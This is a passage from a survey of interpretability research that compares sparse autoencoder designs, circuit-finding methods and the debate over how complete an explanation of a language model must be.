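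| 2026 | Four-layer model, all attention and MLP weights | Needed subcomponents (Bushnaq and colleagues) | 11.8% of compute recovered | None |
| 2026 | GPT-2 small, layer 6 | Rational SAE | Loss up by 0.101 | Bloom's SAE, 2024 |

Only two pairs of results allow a comparison over time. On the indirect object identification task, the circuit that Wang and colleagues built by hand in 2022 agrees with the full model slightly more often than the circuits found by a 2024 search method. Both score close to the maximum, and the newer method's main advantage is speed. For sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, the increase in loss from replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction fell by 29% in two years.

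Three lines show compute recovered, but the researchers replaced very different amounts of very different models, so the similar results for GPT-4 and the four-layer model, both near 10%, are a coincidence.

None of these studies followed one model from year to year under a fixed protocol. SAEBench comes closest because it applies one evaluation to SAE designs from different years. But its Pythia SAEs come from a single release, with old and new designs trained under similar conditions, so it can't show how well people could explain Pythia-160M with the methods they had in 2023. A lack of computing power would not prevent a year-by-year study of GPT-2 small, since Yin and colleagues upgraded each of its SAEs in about four minutes on one consumer graphics card.

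### SAE designs at equal sparsity

SAEBench's SAEs allow a fair comparison of designs. The table gives results from Yin and colleagues for layer 8 of Pythia-160M. Every SAE has 4,096 latents, about 80 of which are active per token. Each rational SAE started from the weights of an older one. All six SAEs reconstruct the same activations, so the ratio of any two SAEs' squared errors equals the ratio of their FVUs.

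| Design | Year of design | L0 | Squared error (ReLU = 1) | Increase in loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2023 | 79 | 1.00 | 0.526 | 92.9% |
| TopK | 2024 | 80 | 0.63 | 0.222 | 97.0% |
| JumpReLU | 2024 | 75 | 0.65 | 0.221 | 97.0% |
| Rational, from ReLU | 2026 | 79 | 0.70 | 0.276 | 96.3% |
| Rational, from JumpReLU | 2026 | 76 | 0.64 | 0.219 | 97.0% |
| Rational, from TopK | 2026 | 79 | 0.62 | 0.206 | 97.2% |

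Nearly all the progress came between 2023 and 2024. Switching from ReLU to TopK SAEs cut the FVU by 37% and the increase in loss by 58%. Over the next two years, the best upgrade of a TopK SAE cut the FVU by a further 2% and the increase in loss by 7%. The upgraded ReLU SAE improved a lot but was still worse than an ordinary TopK SAE. The pattern is similar with 40 active latents, where the upgrade lowered a TopK SAE's increase in loss by only 4%.

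Increasing dictionary size improved SAEs more than two years of new activation functions did. With 80 active latents, a TopK SAE with 65,536 latents had 26% less squared error than one with 4,096, and it raised the loss by 0.114 instead of 0.222.

Yin and colleagues did not test gated SAEs, BatchTopK SAEs or Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, so this table has no results for them. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) proposed computing which latents are active separately from how active they are. It reports that gated SAEs improve on earlier training methods across the whole trade-off between sparsity and accuracy.

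GPT-2 small has fewer public SAEs, and nobody has released a JumpReLU SAE for it. But two well-known ones, Bloom's for the stream entering layer 7 and OpenAI's TopK SAE for the stream leaving layer 6, read the same vector. Bloom's had 59 active latents and raised the loss by 0.153. OpenAI's, with a dictionary a third larger, had 32 and raised it by 0.114. The 2026 upgrades lowered these loss increases to 0.103 and 0.096, respectively. From the oldest of the four SAEs to the best, the increase in loss fell by 37% and the number of active latents fell by nearly half.

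The upgrade also worked at every other layer of GPT-2 small. Averaged over the 12 layers, the increase in loss from Bloom's SAEs fell from 0.133 to 0.084. The squared error improved much less, by between 2% and 22% across layers. At layer 4, the increase in loss fell by 41% but the squared error fell by only 2%, so FVU alone would have shown almost no change. The GPT-2 gains are slightly less certain than the Pythia gains because Yin and colleagues state that their training and test texts did not overlap for Pythia, but don't state this for GPT-2 small, where both came from the same collection of web pages.

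### Whether better reconstruction costs readability or stability

Lower error would be less useful if it came from latents that are harder to read. Yin and colleagues checked this only indirectly, by training classifiers on all the latents of one Pythia SAE for eight tasks. Average accuracy was 93.69% before the upgrade and 93.71% after. This shows that the upgrade kept the information in the latents, but it doesn't show whether they are as readable as before, and Yin and colleagues make no claim about readability.

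Ghosh and colleagues found a more direct conflict when they trained SAEs on a small share of the available activations, chosen at random or by farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly picks the activation farthest from those already chosen. Random selection preserved the model's predictions better, but in 79% of matched comparisons a language model could label the latents from farthest-point sampling more accurately. Using more data brought reconstruction closer to the reference SAE but did not steadily raise the label scores, and in several settings lowered them.

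Average label scores may also understate how much of an SAE's activity is unreadable. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out that researchers usually score a uniform sample of latents, so a latent active on half of all tokens counts no more than one active on a token in a million. An SAE could lower its error by using a few unreadable latents that are active almost everywhere, and its average score would barely change. They suggest weighting each latent's score by how often the latent is active.

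Some newer SAE designs look less stable. In Ghosh and colleagues' tests on Pythia-160M, BatchTopK SAEs matched their reference dictionaries less often than ReLU SAEs did at every amount of data. Choi and colleagues found a related pattern in artificial data with known true directions. The table gives the average cosine similarity between learned and true directions, and the share of variance explained.

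| True directions | ReLU: similarity | TopK: similarity | ReLU: variance explained | TopK: variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 3,000 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 66% | 81% |
| About 6,000 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 63% | 65% |
| About 9,000 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 43% | 40% |

With about 3,000 directions, the TopK SAE reconstructed much better than the ReLU SAE, but its dictionary was no better, so all of the gain came from how it set the values of its latents. With about 6,000, it still reconstructed slightly better, but its dictionary was clearly worse. The ReLU SAE had somewhat more active latents in this second case, so the comparison is less exact, but a researcher who chose by reconstruction score alone would still have picked the SAE with the worse dictionary.

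Artificial data can make a method look better or worse than it is, depending on how researchers generate the data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) report that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in their artificial setup. Choi and colleagues suggest that results on artificial data disagree because recovery depends heavily on the number of features and on how unequal their frequencies are, and nobody knows which setting resembles a real model.

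Across their own settings, the similarity between dictionaries from separate training runs correlated at 0.90 with how well those dictionaries matched the ground truth. Low similarity between runs is therefore a useful warning sign in real models, where the ground truth is unknown. On real activations, Choi and colleagues' search-based method raised agreement between runs by 17.6% over the average of six SAE designs, so better methods can reduce at least some of the instability.

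### Shrinkage, a floor or displacement

The unexplained part could be shrinking as methods improve, approaching a floor, or moving to places that each new method doesn't measure. The evidence for each possibility comes from tests at different scales.

The unexplained part has shrunk in tests on a single layer, at least as measured by the loss. At matched sparsity, the best SAE designs of 2026 increase Pythia-160M's loss less than half as much as the 2023 ReLU design did. But much of this gain came from correcting known faults in the ReLU design, and that part can't be repeated.

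The squared errors look more like a floor. At 80 active latents, TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M with 4,096, 16,384 and 65,536 latents had errors of 1.91, 1.59 and 1.41, in hundredths. Each step quadruples the dictionary, and the second step removed 0.56 times as much error as the first. If every further step removed 0.56 times as much as the one before, the error would approach

$$1.41 - 0.18\left(0.56 + 0.56^2 + \cdots\right) \approx 1.18,$$

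which is 62% of the error of the smallest SAE. The same calculation at 20 and 40 active latents gives 63% and 56%. For the increase in loss at 80 active latents, it gives about 0.06, or only a quarter of the smallest SAE's figure, so a floor in the squared error need not mean an equally high floor in the damage to the model.

Three data points are too few to show whether the pattern continues. A fifth of the latents in the largest SAE were never active on the test text, so a training failure may explain part of the slowdown. Any floor on the error would also depend on the chosen sparsity, since an SAE with 640 active latents has an error of only about 0.15. The upgrades did not eliminate the apparent floor. At 65,536 latents, the rational version of the TopK SAE lowered the error only from 1.41 to 1.39.

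In attempts to explain several layers or a whole model, the unexplained part appears to have moved, with each gain leaving something new to explain elsewhere. The indirect object circuit left out the MLP layers. Attribution graphs cover those layers but leave out the attention patterns. Parameter decomposition splits the weights of both the MLP and attention layers, but it needs a large unexplained network to choose its parts.

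This isn't always the case, however. The rational upgrade reduced the damage at every layer of GPT-2 small without adding any large unexplained component. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would need to report, with each better score, what else runs alongside the explanation, such as a skip connection or a selection network.

Progress can also be hard to see when researchers switch to stricter tests. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a late 2025 post by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, argues that every existing method scores zero on the strongest available tests, so researchers use weaker tests and make progress by passing progressively harder ones. Paulo and Belrose's experiment with written labels on Pythia-160M fits this description, because the labels did about as well as zeros. On this view, the unexplained share could stay near 90% for years while the tests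 became much stricter. The post adds that this creates a bad incentive, because a paper with a stricter test and a similar-looking result seems no more impressive than earlier ones.

### The dispute over full explanation

Researchers have disagreed since at least 2023 about how much of a model an explanation has to cover. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an exchange published that year, centres on head 7 of layer 10 in GPT-2 small, which lowers the score of a token that the model is about to copy from earlier in the text. A defender of the field described this head as the best example of a component explained on all text rather than on one task. Restricting the head to this kind of suppression kept 77% of its effect on the loss, but restricting it to match a more specific account of what it attends to kept only 30–40%.

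A sceptic replied that 30–40% is not a complete explanation and that large models need about 99%. If 0% means replacing the model's output with an average and 100% means matching GPT-4, GPT-2 small already scores most of the way to 100%. An explanation that recovers 90% of GPT-4's performance might therefore cover only abilities that much weaker models share. The sceptic roughly estimated that recovering less than 98% would reduce GPT-4 to the level of GPT-3.5, even if 0% were instead set by a model that predicts from only single words or pairs of words. The sceptic also proposed scoring explanations by the training compute needed to reach the same loss, which is the idea behind the "pretraining compute recovered" metric.

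The defender conceded that the point was strong but made two objections. First, GPT-4 may differ from GPT-3.5 mainly in a few crucial places where one model is right and the other wrong, rather than being slightly better everywhere. If so, average loss would be a poor guide to whether an explanation covers the important abilities. Second, ablation pushes a model into states it never normally reaches, so some of the lost performance could come from the test rather than from a gap in the explanation.

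Later evidence on the second objection partly supports the defender. In Engels's experiment, retraining the model around a fixed SAE removed 30–55% of the increase in loss. The rest remained even after the model had adapted to the reconstruction, which is closer to what the sceptic expected. This remainder could still include features that the SAE missed and the model needs.

The defender also argued that an explanation can be useful if it covers only an important part of what a model does. Smith and colleagues put this idea to the test in 2025, using a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to follow instructions. They trained classifiers to detect harmful requests, then tested them on kinds of disguise that had not been in the training set:

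- A linear classifier on the model's own activations was nearly perfect, including on the new disguises.
- A classifier that used a single SAE latent could not even fit the training examples.
- One that used about 20 latents worked on familiar prompts but did distinctly worse on the new ones.
- Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

A linear classifier trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse on the new disguises than one trained on the original activations, so the part that the SAE left unexplained contained information about harmful intent. Smith and colleagues caution that the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the SAE could be working as designed. The latents did help them find flaws in their data, such as differences in formatting between harmful and harmless prompts.

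*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also found that simpler methods matched the apparent benefits of SAEs on several classification tasks. An accompanying post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, says that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on such tasks, even though newer designs have lowered that loss at a fixed sparsity. Smith and colleagues' team gave basic SAE research a lower priority, though they did not call SAEs useless. They advised researchers to spend less effort on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, which had improved so much in the Pythia-160M comparison, and suggested studying known defects instead. They praised Matryoshka SAEs for reducing one such defect, in which a general latent tends to switch off where a more specific one is active.

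Neel Nanda, who leads that team, once hoped that researchers could fully reverse-engineer models. In a July 2025 interview with Wiblin, he set the lower target of identifying 90% of the concepts a model uses, 90% of the time, which he said should help if other safety techniques fill the gaps. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda argues for choosing problems by their relevance to safety and measuring success on concrete tasks. One of his examples is a study in which adding a vector to a model's activations worked better than more complex methods.

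Others still aim for full understanding. Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* expresses confidence that researchers can build advanced systems that people understand. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that an incomplete understanding may fail without warning when models change, and that a method is more likely to keep working if researchers know why it works. As evidence of progress, it compares the 2022 indirect object circuit with circuits in new models that OpenAI trained to have sparse connections. The newer circuits explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, while the older one needed 26 whole heads of 64 channels each. The newer circuits also passed a slightly stricter test, which replaced the rest of the model with averages taken from general text instead of prompts for the same task.

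A commenter on the post called full human understanding unattainable because a person could not hold all the detail of a large model in mind. The commenter added that answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out any hidden structure elsewhere in the model that could change the answer. Strong but inconclusive arguments are a natural fallback, but the commenter thought backup components and heads that work against the answer make these difficult too. The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small contains both.

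Another commenter asked whether researchers might find a good explanation for each small region of a model's inputs but none for the whole. Rai, Geva and Yao's results suggest this could happen, since none of the circuits they found for variants of the indirect object task transferred fully in both directions. A correct explanation for one kind of prompt would then be little help in explaining the next kind.

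The author's modest next goal is to build an understandable version of GPT-1. That would be a new model, so building it would not explain any more of GPT-2 small. The author guesses that researchers could extend the technique to existing models, for example by training a sparse model to share its internal representations with an ordinary one on a narrow set of texts.
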